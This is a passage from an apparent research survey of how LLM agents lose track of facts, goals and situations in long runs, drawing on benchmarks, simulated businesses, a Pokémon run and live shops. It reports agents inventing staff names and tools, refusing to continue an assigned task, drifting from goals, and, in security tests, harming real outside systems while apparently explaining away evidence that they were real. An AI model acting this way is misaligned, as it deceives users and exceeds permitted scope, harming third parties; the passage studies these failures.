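The models did better when the message matched the database. A false report of success could lead them to skip a necessary step, and a false report of failure could lead them to repeat a step already done. In tasks where the change had added a row to the database, Claude Sonnet 5 added the row again in 51% of runs after a false report of failure, compared with 4% after a true report of success. Wording may account for part of the effect, because the failure message included a statement that no data had changed, while the success message had no matching statement that data had changed.

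Such mismatches also arise without any editing. In the runs from which Pakhomov and colleagues drew their grids, agents declared the task finished 1,074 times, and in 393 of those cases the grid held a wrong value whose entry a tool had confirmed. Neither experiment varied the number of errors in the history, so they don't show whether GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 self-conditions. But they show why the remedy for self-conditioning in a running sum can make an agent perform worse. A record of a mistake may encourage more mistakes, but it may also be the agent's only evidence that something in the world still needs fixing.

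## Studies that classify agents' failures

To learn how often agents fail for different reasons in ordinary work, some researchers collect failed episodes and sort them by cause. Experiments on length or on earlier errors can show that obsolete statements and old mistakes do harm, but not how often they cause failures in ordinary work, because the researchers choose in advance what will trouble the agent. To classify failures, researchers define mutually exclusive categories, write rules for choosing between them, and have people or language models label each failure. Usually two judges label the same failures independently, to check whether they agree on when each category applies.

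Two judges who both put most failures in one category will often agree by chance. Cohen's κ corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the judges agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each judge uses each label. κ is 1 when the judges agree on every case and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

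### How many failures are state drift

Fan and colleagues count a failure as state drift only after ruling out other causes. The judge checks whether the needed fact was in the context, whether the agent understood what kind of answer to give, whether the answer was right but in the wrong format, whether the agent should have said that it didn't know, and then whether it used the current value but reasoned badly from it. If none of these explains the failure, it counts as drift when the answer matches a stale or incomplete version of the fact.

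The cleanest test used a version of LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about past conversations, that puts all the necessary evidence in the prompt, so no failure can be due to retrieval. DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 36 of 306 questions wrong. A DeepSeek judge classified 23 of these failures as drift, and GPT-4o classified 20 as drift. The two judges agreed on 25 of the 36 failures (16 as drift and 9 as something else), or 69.4%. Chance alone would produce 51.5% agreement, so Cohen's κ is 0.37, which is weak. Two passes by the same DeepSeek judge agreed better, with a κ of 0.67, but a judge can make the same mistakes on both passes.

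Fan and colleagues counted only the 16 failures that both judges called drift, or 44%. Drift was still the largest category, ahead of 10 questions the model should have declined to answer and 9 formatting errors. With so few failures, the true share could plausibly lie between 30% and 60%. The share also varies widely between tasks. In MemoryArena, where agents carry information through a series of linked tasks, drift made up 63.5% of failures in shopping, 38.5% in search and 19.0% in travel planning. The travel-planning agents more often misunderstood the task.

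Even these figures are probably too high. Two people labelled 12 failures, half of which Fan and colleagues had picked because the judges disagreed about them. The model judge labelled six of the 12 as drift, while one person labelled one as drift and the other labelled three. The researchers therefore treat their rates as upper limits.

The drift category is also broader than its name suggests, because it includes failures in which no fact has gone out of date. In one LongMemEval case, a user talked at length about a 20-gallon fish tank, described a 5-gallon tank, and mentioned once, in a question about plants, a 1-gallon tank set up for a friend's child. When asked how many tanks there were, including the child's, the model left one out and answered two. Such omissions may be more common than reliance on old values. Of the 14 failures on questions that combined several conversations, 10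 were drift, compared with 2 of the 8 on questions about an updated fact.

### Scenarios with a known cause

Even when judges agreed that a failure was drift, their agreement on why the agent had used the wrong value was close to chance (κ near zero). Fan and colleagues therefore built StateMemBench, in which each scenario tests for a cause chosen in advance. A program generates a sequence of events, such as rules, updates and exceptions, and replays it to compute the right answer. It also computes the answers that faulty strategies would give, such as trusting the value mentioned most often or repeating an old total. A language model then turns the events into a conversation. The benchmark scores an agent's answer as drift if it matches the answer from the faulty strategy that the scenario targets.

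In a status scenario, a value changes but an earlier, more emphatic decision still stands out. For example, a user decides to leave any quarterly bonus under $1,900 in a checking account and put any bonus over $6,200 into a retirement account, with other uses for amounts in between. A bonus of $7,017 arrives, and the user says firmly that it will go into the retirement account. The next bonus is $1,517. When the user asks whether to fund the retirement account "like last time", the right answer is to leave the money in checking.

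In a salience scenario, the wrong option gets more attention than the right one. For example, a research team agrees that the model with the best score will head the main table of its paper. BERT scores 0.448 and a simpler baseline scores 0.338. Team members keep calling BERT their reference point, and one of them later mentions in passing that the baseline has reached 0.695. The baseline should now head the table, but an agent swayed by the emphasis on BERT will choose BERT.

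A sequence scenario tests whether the agent recalculates after a change. A shopper orders 10 packs of snacks a week and calculates that two weeks will take 20. The shopper later cuts the order to 7 packs a week. The two-week total should now be 14, but the only total stated so far is 20.

Compound scenarios combine these traps. Suppose the shopper also buys from a warehouse store whenever an order reaches 15 packs. The agent then has to recalculate the total and notice that the order no longer qualifies. The control scenarios test whether agents discard old values too readily. For example, the shopper might wonder aloud whether 7 packs would be enough but leave the order at 10, so the total is still 20.

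With the whole conversation in context, GPT-5.4 Nano answered 27.7% of the questions correctly, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-9B each answered 14.9% correctly. DeepSeek gave the drift answer 64% of the time. These are small or cheap models run with reasoning switched off, so their scores are weak evidence about frontier models. The scores are also low partly because the researchers kept a trap scenario only if Claude Haiku 4.5, itself a small model, usually failed it. Nearly every system that could answer at all did well on the controls, where the old value is right.

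Context rot is unlikely to explain these errors. The short conversations contain about 3,000 tokens and the long ones 7,000 to 15,000, yet DeepSeek did slightly better on the long ones (17.4%) than on the short ones (13.2%). The mix of traps may differ between the two sets, so the small gain means little, but there is no sign that length caused the errors.

The sequence scenarios are relevant to the prediction that values which depend on a changed fact go stale before the fact itself. Most of the memory and search systems in the study scored close to zero on these scenarios, even though the conversations state the calculation. This shows how easily agents leave a dependent value unchanged. But StateMemBench doesn't also test whether the model knows the new weekly amount, so the model may have missed the change altogether.

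### Recognizing a change and acting on it

STALE, the benchmark by Chao and colleagues, tests the same change in more than one way. In each of its 400 scenarios, a later remark implies that an earlier fact no longer holds, amid up to 150,000 tokens of unrelated conversation. In half of the scenarios, the remark concerns the same fact, as with the move from Seattle to Portland. In the other half, it concerns another fact that the earlier one depends on, as with the cyclist's broken leg.

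Each scenario has three questions, which the model answers in separate runs. For the cyclist, the direct question is whether the user still commutes by bike. A neutral request asks for a commuting plan for the week, and a loaded request asks for a maintenance plan because the user rides every day. These are the percentages of correct answers for the two models that did best:

| Question | Gemini 3.1 Pro, same fact | Gemini 3.1 Pro, dependent fact | Qwen3.5-27B, same fact | Qwen3.5-27B, dependent fact |
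|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 92 | 69 | 76 | 42 |
| Neutral request | 71 | 55 | 39 | 23 |
| Loaded request | 30 | 14 | 4 | 3.5 |

Gemini averaged 55.2% across all six settings, and GPT-5.4 averaged 15.7%. A model graded the answers, and its grades matched human grades 95.8% of the time.

These results support situation-model theory's prediction that superseded facts will keep interfering even when an agent can state the current ones. When the same fact had changed, Gemini answered 92% of the direct questions correctly but only 30% of the loaded requests. So in at least 62% of the scenarios, it recognized the change when asked about it but went along with the old fact when a request assumed it. Some of this may be compliance, since an assistant learns to give users what they ask for. But even with neutral requests, which assume nothing, Gemini got the direct question right and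 the request wrong in at least 21% of the scenarios. The students in the warehouse studies similarly blamed the fire on paint that they knew was not there.

Both models also did worse on dependent facts than on directly changed ones, whichever question they answered, as the prediction about dependent values implies. But the two halves of the benchmark use different scenarios, and the evidence for a change is sometimes weaker in the dependent half. In one example, a user who had settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during a spell of dry heat. This counts as proof that the user has moved, though a sensible reader might think the user is on a trip.

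Agents often retrieve the new evidence and still answer wrongly. LightMem, a memory system running on GPT-4o mini, retrieved the new evidence for 77.5% of the direct questions but answered more than half of those wrongly. The system often found the old entry that a new remark contradicted, but it marked only 3.3% of those entries as needing an update. The unmarked entries stayed in the memory store alongside the new ones, with equal standing. In two Qwen models, Chao and colleagues found little attention from the new conversation to the old one. This fits evidence from studies of model internals that models mostly work out the current state when a question requires it.

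### Losing the goal

An agent can also lose track of its goal, which is a failure on the intention dimension of a situation model. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this goal drift by having agents manage a simulated stock portfolio. The instructions set a goal, such as maximizing profit, but the agents also received news stories and emails that pressured them toward a different one, such as cutting emissions. The main drift score measures how much this pressure reduces the share of the budget that an agent invests in line with its goal. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2.

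All four models drifted. When the instructions only stated that the goal was profit, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. More forceful instructions reduced drift considerably, and the best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens. In another version, the agents had to pursue a temporary goal before returning to their main one, and they drifted more when the temporary phase lasted longer.

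*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) ran the same simulation for 30 steps with seven newer models and configurations, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found almost no drift under this pressure. But when these models took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning continued in the wrong direction. The record of the earlier model's errors misled some capable models, as failed drafts of a mathematics solution did.

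Some models followed a new goal when making new decisions but did not undo the results of the old one. In one experiment, GPT-4o mini worked for 32 steps toward a temporary goal of low emissions, then for 10 more steps after the goal changed to profit. A newer model then took over. Most of the newer models put each new quarterly budget into profitable stocks but did not sell the low-emission stocks already in the portfolio, although their instructions were to use the whole budget. Leaving the old port number in a log-in test is the same kind of mistake.

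Some apparent goal drift is a reasonable reading of vague instructions. Menon and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini drifted when the instructions didn't say that the budget included stocks already held, and stopped drifting when they did. In a separate test, they changed the goal in the instructions from profit to low emissions partway through a run. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit, while Claude with reasoning usually switched. After the change, the context still contained 15 steps in which the agent had pursued profit, and the new emails also contained arguments for profit.

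An agent can lose sight of its goal without any outside pressure. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "goal drift" for cases where a temporary subgoal displaces the overall goal. In its example, an agent needs an actress's name to answer a further question about her. It finds the name in its first search, then runs three more searches about the same film. The agent continued as if its subgoal were still unmet, whereas human readers find a character's completed goals harder to recall than unmet ones.

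Shen and colleagues trained a second model to supervise agents and step in when they strayed. With about one intervention per task, it raised scores on seven question-answering benchmarks by an average of 6.66 points, compared with 1.84 points for the same model without training. However, the training rewarded any intervention that improved the final answer, whether or not the agent had lost its goal, so the gain shows only that well-timed hints help.

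### Where errors enter a run

A wrong final answer or a failed test may come long after the mistake that caused it. To locate such mistakes, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,184 failed runs by coding agents on command-line tasks in *Failure as a Process*. The agents ran seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, in three harnesses. Annotators marked three steps in each run: the decisive error, the point of no return (after which the agent never got back on course), and the first visible sign of trouble. In the median run, the decisive error came at step 7, the point of no return at about step 12, and the first visible sign at about step 16. The median failed run lasted 27 steps.

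In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, a command that should have moved it into the repository failed without producing any output. The agent took this to mean the command had worked and wrote the whole site in the wrong folder. The first error message appeared at step 23, when the agent tried to save its work to the repository.

Zhao and colleagues call 57.9% of decisive errors epistemic, meaning that the agent had or could have had the information it needed but didn't use it properly. The largest group of these, 30.7% of all errors, came from false premises, such as the belief about the folder. In another 14.9%, the agent ignored or forgot an explicit requirement. This figure is a rough measure of how often agents lose part of the goal when nobody is trying to distract them. Lack of knowledge or skill accounted for 32.8%.

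Few of these errors look like state drift, where an agent relies on a value that used to be right. The agent was never in the repository, so its picture of the world was wrong from the start, and later steps built on it. An agent would avoid many such failures by checking its assumptions early, but not by merely keeping its notes up to date.

The annotators agreed closely, with κ between 0.78 and 0.94 depending on the label. But they both started from the same draft, written by Claude Opus 4.6, which probably increased their agreement. They also knew how each run ended, and the errors were much harder to spot in real time. When another model read the runs as they unfolded, it flagged fewer than 9% of failures before the point of no return.

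*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 95 failed runs by teams of agents, most of them on research questions. The original fault typically occurred 18% of the way through a run. In 68 of the runs, something in the transcript contradicted the mistaken belief before the run failed. Agents acted on this evidence in only 7 of these runs. In 41, an agent received it but never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on regardless. When agents changed their plans, they usually changed the next action but kept the underlying belief.

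Claude did all the labelling for this study, and no person checked a sample. People had earlier marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, which allows a partial check. Claude's choice was within one step of theirs in 59% of those runs and usually earlier in the rest. The study also covered only failures, so it can't show how often successful agents ignore contrary evidence. Zhao and colleagues compared failed and successful runs. In 37% of failed runs, the agent responded to at least one sign of an error before the point of no return, compared with 92% of successful runs. Part of the gap is due to the measure itself, because failed runs often reach that point within a few steps, while successful runs never reach it and so give the agent more time to respond.

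Categories based on symptoms can hide these differences. Wang and colleagues labelled 44 runs "incorrect verification", but the underlying faults included invented facts, bad decisions, misread results and garbled instructions. In one widely used collection of failures, 26 of the 58 runs by one agent team ended because the model provider's content filter crashed them. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The collection's labels attribute 4 of those 25 failures to the coordinating agent and 21 to other agents.

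In both studies, most decisive errors came early. If a long context were the main cause, they should have come late, when the context is fullest, so this is evidence against length as the main cause in runs of this size. But the runs were short, and annotators who look for the origin of a failure will tend to pick an early step. Early steps may also be difficult for a separate reason, because that is when an agent first forms its picture of the task. Neither study recorded when the agent's surroundings changed, so neither can test the prediction that errors cluster at those changes more than they grow with the length of the episode.

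### Detecting a general breakdown

Some failures have no single decisive error, because the agent's behaviour as a whole falls apart. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tried to detect such "meltdowns" automatically from the disorder of an agent's tool calls. For the last five calls, they compute the entropy

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

where p_i is the share of those calls that used tool i. Five calls to one tool give an entropy of zero, and calls to five different tools give 2.32 bits. The detector reports a meltdown when H rises above 1.711 bits and is higher than it was five steps earlier.

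Khanal and colleagues applied this to 23,392 runs by ten open models. On tasks that would take a person at least two hours, they reported meltdowns in 19% of runs by DeepSeek V3 and 13% of runs by MiniMax M2.5, which were among the three most successful models on those tasks. They reported none for seven of the other eight models, including the weakest. They suggest that strong models try more ambitious strategies and sometimes lose control of them.

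A simpler possible explanation is that the successful models used their tools in more varied ways. Five calls spread as evenly as possible over three tools give 1.52 bits, while five calls that use four tools give 1.92. The detector therefore responds whenever an agent uses at least four different tools in five calls after a less varied stretch. An agent working normally does this when it lists a folder, reads a file, edits it, runs the tests and reads the result.

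The measure also misses the most familiar kind of breakdown, in which an agent keeps repeating the same action. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. If an agent in this position checks for messages with the same tool each time, its entropy is zero, and the detector classifies it as perfectly orderly.

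## Traces from long simulated, game and live runs

Reading the full record of a run, called a trace, can reveal breakdowns that a detector counting tool calls would miss. The longest published traces come from agents that ran simulated businesses, played video games or managed real shops, sometimes for months. Readers can follow an error in these traces from the first false belief to its last consequence. The traces are a poor guide to how common such errors are, because people tend to publish the strangest episodes. They also rarely show what caused an error, because nobody can repeat a month in a real shop with only one detail changed.

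### A simulated vending machine

In February 2025, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, published *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a simulation of a very simple business, a vending machine. The agent was given $500 and a machine with 12 slots, and was charged $2 a day. It had to find suppliers, order goods by email, set prices and keep the machine stocked. GPT-4o wrote the suppliers' replies, and a formula calculated each day's sales from the prices, the weather, the day of the week and the variety of goods. The agent instructed a second agent to do physical work, such as moving goods from storage into the machine. Each action took between five minutes and five hours of simulated time, and the agent could skip to the next morning.

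A run lasted up to 2,000 messages and typically used about 25 million tokens. The harness showed the agent only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history. To make up for this, the agent had three memory stores: a scratchpad, a set of labelled entries and a database that it could search by meaning. Backlund and Petersson planned five runs for each of nine models. One person also played for five hours, with no more preparation than the models had. The score was the final value of the business, counting cash and unsold goods. These are some of the results:

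| Player | Average final value | Lowest final value | Share of run before sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 80% |
| Person (one run) | $844 | $844 | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 44% |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $420 | 73% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 13% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 50% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did very well in its best run and sold nothing in its worst. In the best run, it tracked how many units of each product remained and how fast they sold, and it worked out that sales rose at weekends. Even in that run, it ordered new goods when the vending machine ran low although it still had some in storage, and it wrote a long summary in its scratchpad every day but never read one back.

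### From a delivery date to a closed business

Most of the failures began when the agent assumed too early that an order had arrived. A supplier would confirm the order by email and give an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, the agent would tell the second agent to put the goods in the machine. If the delivery wasn't coming until later in the day, the second agent found nothing in storage and reported an error. The first agent only had to wait for the email announcing the delivery, or check storage again later, but it decided that something was broken and tried to fix it.

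The agent has treated a prediction as an observation. Suppose it is 95% sure that the goods have arrived, and that restocking fails 2% of the time when the goods are in storage and every time when they are not. After a failure, the belief-state calculation gives 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.019 for "arrived" and 1 × 0.05 = 0.05 for "not arrived", so the probability that the goods have arrived drops to about 0.28. Even a confident agent should then doubt its assumption, but the agents in these traces kept it and looked for a fault elsewhere.

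Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days. When restocking failed, the agent searched for a support team that did not exist and sent urgent emails to imaginary executives. It also mistakenly treated ten days without sales as the condition for business failure, when the actual condition was ten days without paying the daily fee. It therefore announced that it was closing the business. The simulation kept charging the $2 daily fee, a sign that the business was still open, but the agent took the charges for theft and reported them to the FBI in a simulated email.

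The agent announced at message 245 that the business had closed, but the run continued until message 1,076. Whenever the agent stopped using its tools, the harness told it to continue its mission, and it replied that there was no longer a business to run. Each of its conclusions was fairly reasonable if the previous one was true, which helps explain why it never went back to the delivery date. Its repeated refusals may also have made further refusals more likely, much as wrong totals led to more wrong totals in the self-conditioning experiments.

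Other models made the same first mistake but then failed in different ways. In its worst run, o3-mini began describing its tool calls in prose instead of making them, and continued for about 1,300 messages. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its starting money. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked storage once, before its goods arrived, and accused the supplier of keeping its money. It wrote to the supplier every day, cutting its deadline for a refund from 30 days to one second, and eventually demanded $30,926.50 over an order worth $272.50.

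A few runs recovered. In one, Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure at message 245. More than 800 messages later, it reread a delivery email and noticed that the supplier had sent it after the failed attempt to restock. It then restocked the machine and made some sales.

### Whether the history was too long

Backlund and Petersson checked whether the agents collapsed simply because their histories had grown too long. The visible history grows to 30,000 tokens and then stays at that length, so if growing length were the whole cause, sales should stop before the history is full. For seven of the nine models, sales stopped on average after the history was full, and the average gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 51 days. Across the nine models, the correlation between the day the history filled up and the day sales stopped was only 0.167.

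That correlation depends heavily on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, and rises to 0.81 without it. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling on day 25, but its history would not fill until day 111. Its average and lowest scores are identical to the cent, which suggests they come from a single run. Even a correlation of 0.81 would not prove that a full history causes collapse, because a model that writes more each day fills its history sooner and also gets through fewer days in 2,000 messages.

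The 51-day gap isn't decisive either. A full history might make every step slightly less reliable, and the fatal mistake could then come weeks later. The harness also starts dropping the oldest messages once the history is full, so the agent may no longer see an old order or a supplier's terms.

In a separate test, GPT-4o mini did worse with longer histories (10,000, 30,000 or 60,000 tokens, with five runs for each), which is consistent with context rot. But it also deteriorated with only 10,000 tokens, so it could fail without a long context. Financial pressure wasn't the main cause either. When Backlund and Petersson removed the daily fee, GPT-4o mini sold no more than before and seemed to get stuck skipping from one day to the next.

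The traces are better evidence than these comparisons. The failures usually began at a delivery, which fits the prediction that errors cluster when the agent's situation changes. However, a delivery is also one of the few points in this simulation where a single mistake can stop the whole business, and the study did not count the deliveries that agents handled correctly. The comparison with people is even weaker, because it used only one player and so can't show how much human results vary. All nine models are now old, and Andon Labs has released a successor benchmark, Vending-Bench 2.

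### An item that did not exist

A false belief can last longer if the agent writes it down. In context poisoning, a false statement enters an agent's notes or summary and influences its later actions. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the best-known case, which occurred while Gemini 2.5 Pro was playing Pokémon Blue, a Game Boy game in which the player explores a large world and trains creatures to fight.

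Joel Zhang, a developer with no connection to Google, built the harness and streamed the game online. The harness copied facts about the game from the Game Boy's memory into text and recorded each square of the map as the agent explored it. Every 100 turns, it replaced the record of the agent's actions with a summary, and every 1,000 turns it compressed the summaries too. The agent also kept a list of goals. Every 25 turns, a second copy of Gemini read the same context and looked for mistakes.

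At one point in Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player gives him a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes, the guard wants tea, an item that Pokémon Blue doesn't contain. Gemini seems to have learned the later version in training. Several times it concluded that it needed the tea, and it spent many hours looking for it or trying to give it to the guard.

*DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* explains that once an invented item is in the goal list, the agent can become fixed on a goal it can't achieve. Suppose the list says "find the tea" when there is no tea. The model reads this at every turn and searches another building. The next summary records the search as work toward the goal, so the tea now appears in both the goal list and the summary. An ordinary mistake might fade after a few failed searches, but according to Google, errors like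 this can take a very long time to undo.

Google also names the second copy of Gemini as a source of these fixations. It had the same training as the main agent and received the same goals and summaries, so it had little independent information for spotting mistakes in them. A checker probably needs some separate evidence about the world to catch this kind of error.

Poisoned notes led Gemini to some strange plans. It walked into a house and out again, hoping a guard would move. In other cases, instead of trying to leave on foot, it deliberately let all its Pokémon faint, which returns the player to the nearest Pokémon Center but costs half the player's money.

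The goal list also helped the agent keep to a plan. After losing to a strong opponent, the agent spent more than 24 hours training two creatures for a rematch, and won. But the list could preserve a mistaken plan just as well. The false statements Google describes were in the goals and summaries, which the model wrote, whereas the map came directly from the game.

For the second run, Zhang told Gemini to play as a newcomer and disregard what it knew about the game. It then avoided several of its earlier false beliefs, though it may also have lost some useful knowledge. It finished in 406.5 hours, compared with 813 for the first run. But Zhang had improved the harness during the first run, and the second used a newer version of the model, so it isn't clear how much the instruction helped.

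Google also reports that when the context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. Google calls this anecdotal, and the longer context also contained more old actions, so length itself may not have been the cause. When the agent's creatures were weak, it kept reasoning about healing them or escaping, and it sometimes stopped using its route-finding tool. Google calls this "panic", but the agent was also in harder parts of the game at those times.

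### Shops with real customers

For about a month in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, consisting of a small fridge with some baskets on top and a tablet for payments. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent, nicknamed Claudius, took requests from employees over Slack, while people from Andon Labs restocked the fridge. Claudius kept notes on things like its cash balance because the full history would not have fit in its context.

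Claudius lost money and made several mistakes about its own business. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. When a customer pointed out that almost all the shop's customers qualified for its staff discount, Claudius announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but it resumed within days.

On March 31, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs, where no such person worked. When an employee pointed this out, it threatened to find another restocking service. It also claimed to have signed its contract in person at the home address of the family in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it promised to deliver goods itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, and Claudius sent several emails to Anthropic's security team.

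Claudius then realized that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes described a meeting, which never took place, where security staff told it that, as a joke, someone had modified it to believe it was human. Afterwards it stopped claiming to be a person. The false note seems to have helped, perhaps because it reconciled Claudius's claims with what everyone was telling it.

Anthropic does not know what set off the episode. The instructions described Claudius as a vending machine owner with a home office, although they also called it a digital agent. They also described Slack as email. Either might have contributed, but the confusion happened only once, so there is no other case to compare it with.

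By August 2025, Andon Labs had placed seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with agents based on six models. Its *Safety Report* (2025) describes agents that gave customers false information about their orders. Sometimes the correct information no longer fitted in the context, and sometimes the agent did not use a tool to check. Most agents apologized and corrected themselves when challenged.

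An agent can say something false without having lost track of the facts. When an Andon Labs employee asked who made sure prices were fair, an agent based on gpt-oss-20b described a pricing team with four roles. The employee asked for their names, and the agent acknowledged in its reasoning that it had no real ones, then made up four. A GPT-5 agent claimed to have a tool for filling an Amazon shopping cart and, when questioned, invented the tool's name and settings. The published record of that exchange doesn't include the agent's reasoning, so readers can't tell whether it believed the tool existed.

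In another case, the harness was at fault. It gave the agent only each customer's name, so customers could impersonate an employee by copying the employee's name and profile. These impersonators persuaded the agent to offer MacBooks for $5 each, but a person had to approve purchases and no order went through.

Andon Labs also saw agents' language become more and more extreme, sometimes until they no longer used their tools efficiently. In one deployment, an agent acting as chief executive needed staff to handle refunds. When the staff didn't respond for some time, the agent began to describe an apocalyptic "payment crisis" and filled its records with notes and tasks that had almost no practical content. Those notes would have been little help later in working out which customers were still waiting.

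Anthropic's follow-up report, also called *Project Vend* (2025), describes a second phase of the experiment with much of the set-up changed. Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5. It now had a customer database, reminders, and an inventory that always showed what it had paid for each item. Its instructions required it to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Weeks with a loss became rare. But the model, tools and instructions all changed, and employees were also tiring of playing tricks on it, so it's impossible to tell how much each change helped.

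Some of the confusion remained. During a vote on a name for a new chief-executive agent, Claudius mixed up naming the agent with choosing who would do the job, and announced that an employee named Mihir was now chief executive. Left alone at night, Claudius and the chief-executive agent sometimes exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning.

Agents still lose track of their own decisions in 2026. Andon Labs leased a shop in San Francisco and gave $100,000 to Luna, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reported that Luna was in charge of hiring, stock, prices and suppliers in April. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna lost the staff rota the day after the shop opened and emailed every employee to ask someone to come in.

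Luna also wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training for months, but did not apply the policy. Andon Labs then told it to search its memory for its own rules and decide whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna recommended ending the employee's contract, and people at the company reviewed and carried out the decision. HRKatha (2026) reported the dismissal in August.

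This looks like a retrieval failure. Luna knew about the late arrivals and could find the policy once someone told it to look, but a late arrival did not prompt it to search. People stepped in to help in all of these shops, so the traces don't show how the agents would have done alone.

Live runs of different models are hard to compare as well. The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months* describes how Andon Labs gave Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok a station each, with the same prompt and $20. The stations turned out very differently, but with only one per model, chance could explain much of the difference.

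### When the instructions are wrong about the world

In September 2026, Anthropic examined four incidents in which agents started with a false picture of their surroundings. Claude models were told in the instructions for a set of security tests that they were in a simulation with no internet access. A configuration mistake gave them access to the real internet, and they took harmful actions against outside systems.

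The picture was wrong from the first instruction, so this was not state drift. The run with GPT-5's website in the wrong folder is a closer match, but its first error message came late, while signs of the real internet appeared repeatedly in these incidents.

To test whether Claude Mythos 5 could recognize those signs, Anthropic showed each tool result from its run to a separate copy of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. In the original run, the model's reasoning clearly reached that conclusion for only 1% of its actions. Part of the gap may arise because only the copies were asked directly, and the original model did not address the question for 27% of its actions. But for the remaining 72%, it described what it saw as part of the simulation.

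Anthropic also paused a copy of the run at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Early in the run, the model acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers. That share later fell and was close to zero after the first compaction, then rose to about 40% after the second. The second summary may have left out some of the model's accumulated reasons for thinking it was in a simulation, but two compactions in one run are too few to tell.

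The model's own recent activity also made it harder to correct. Anthropic added a reminder of which systems the task allowed the model to touch. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing in its context, but in only 40% when three turns of its own activity came after the reminder.

Two other models went wrong in different ways. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It later recognized the name of a real company and stopped, but when Anthropic replayed the run from that point, it stopped only 5.5% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognized that its target was a real company, but it assumed that the company was part of the exercise and so misjudged what the task permitted.

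It is also unclear how far Claude Mythos 5 believed what it wrote. In July, Anthropic had explained the incidents by saying the models appeared to think their targets were simulated. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' own statements. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make the surroundings look more real, Claude Mythos 5 mentioned more often that they might be real, but behaved much the same. It abandoned its original route only when the transcript explicitly described the system as being on the public internet. It also acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when it was promised that operators would not read them, compared with 13% otherwise.

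The model may therefore have interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. If so, a more accurate record of the situation would not be enough to stop it, because the model could explain away the record too.

### The cases by dimension

Most of these errors fit one of the event-indexing model's five dimensions:

| Dimension | Agent | What the agent's picture contained | What was true |
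|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Several Vending-Bench agents | The goods have arrived | They will arrive later that day |
| Space | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, best vending run | The business needs new stock | It has stock in storage |
| Protagonist | Claudius | The shopkeeper is a person | The shopkeeper is a language model |
| Causation | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shortest vending run | Someone is stealing $2 a day | An open business owes a daily fee |
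| Intention | Gemini in Pokémon Blue | The next goal is to find tea | The next goal is to buy a drink |

The vending runs suggest that an error on one dimension can lead to errors on others. The agent was first wrong about when the goods would arrive, then about why restocking had failed, and finally about whether it still had a job to do. Sorting the errors takes some judgement. The tea mistake, for example, concerns both what will make the guard move and the agent's next goal.

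Errors about space are rare in these traces, perhaps because the tasks made space easy to keep track of. The harness drew the map for Gemini, and the vending agents had to distinguish only two places, a machine and a storeroom.

The mistaken-simulation incidents don't fit any of the event-indexing model's five dimensions, because the AI models were wrong about whether the events were real. The event-indexing model may lack a dimension for this because readers usually know whether they are reading news or fiction. In Zwaan's experiment, the label on a passage changed what people remembered of it, and in the security tests a false label seems to have changed how the AI models interpreted what they saw.

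## Trials of summaries, notes and memory stores

Agents in the vending-machine and Pokémon runs wrote regular summaries but still lost track of what was true. Even so, developers have to shorten or reorganize long transcripts. The methods they use lose different kinds of information, and in trials some have done worse than leaving the transcript unchanged.

### How harnesses shorten and store the record

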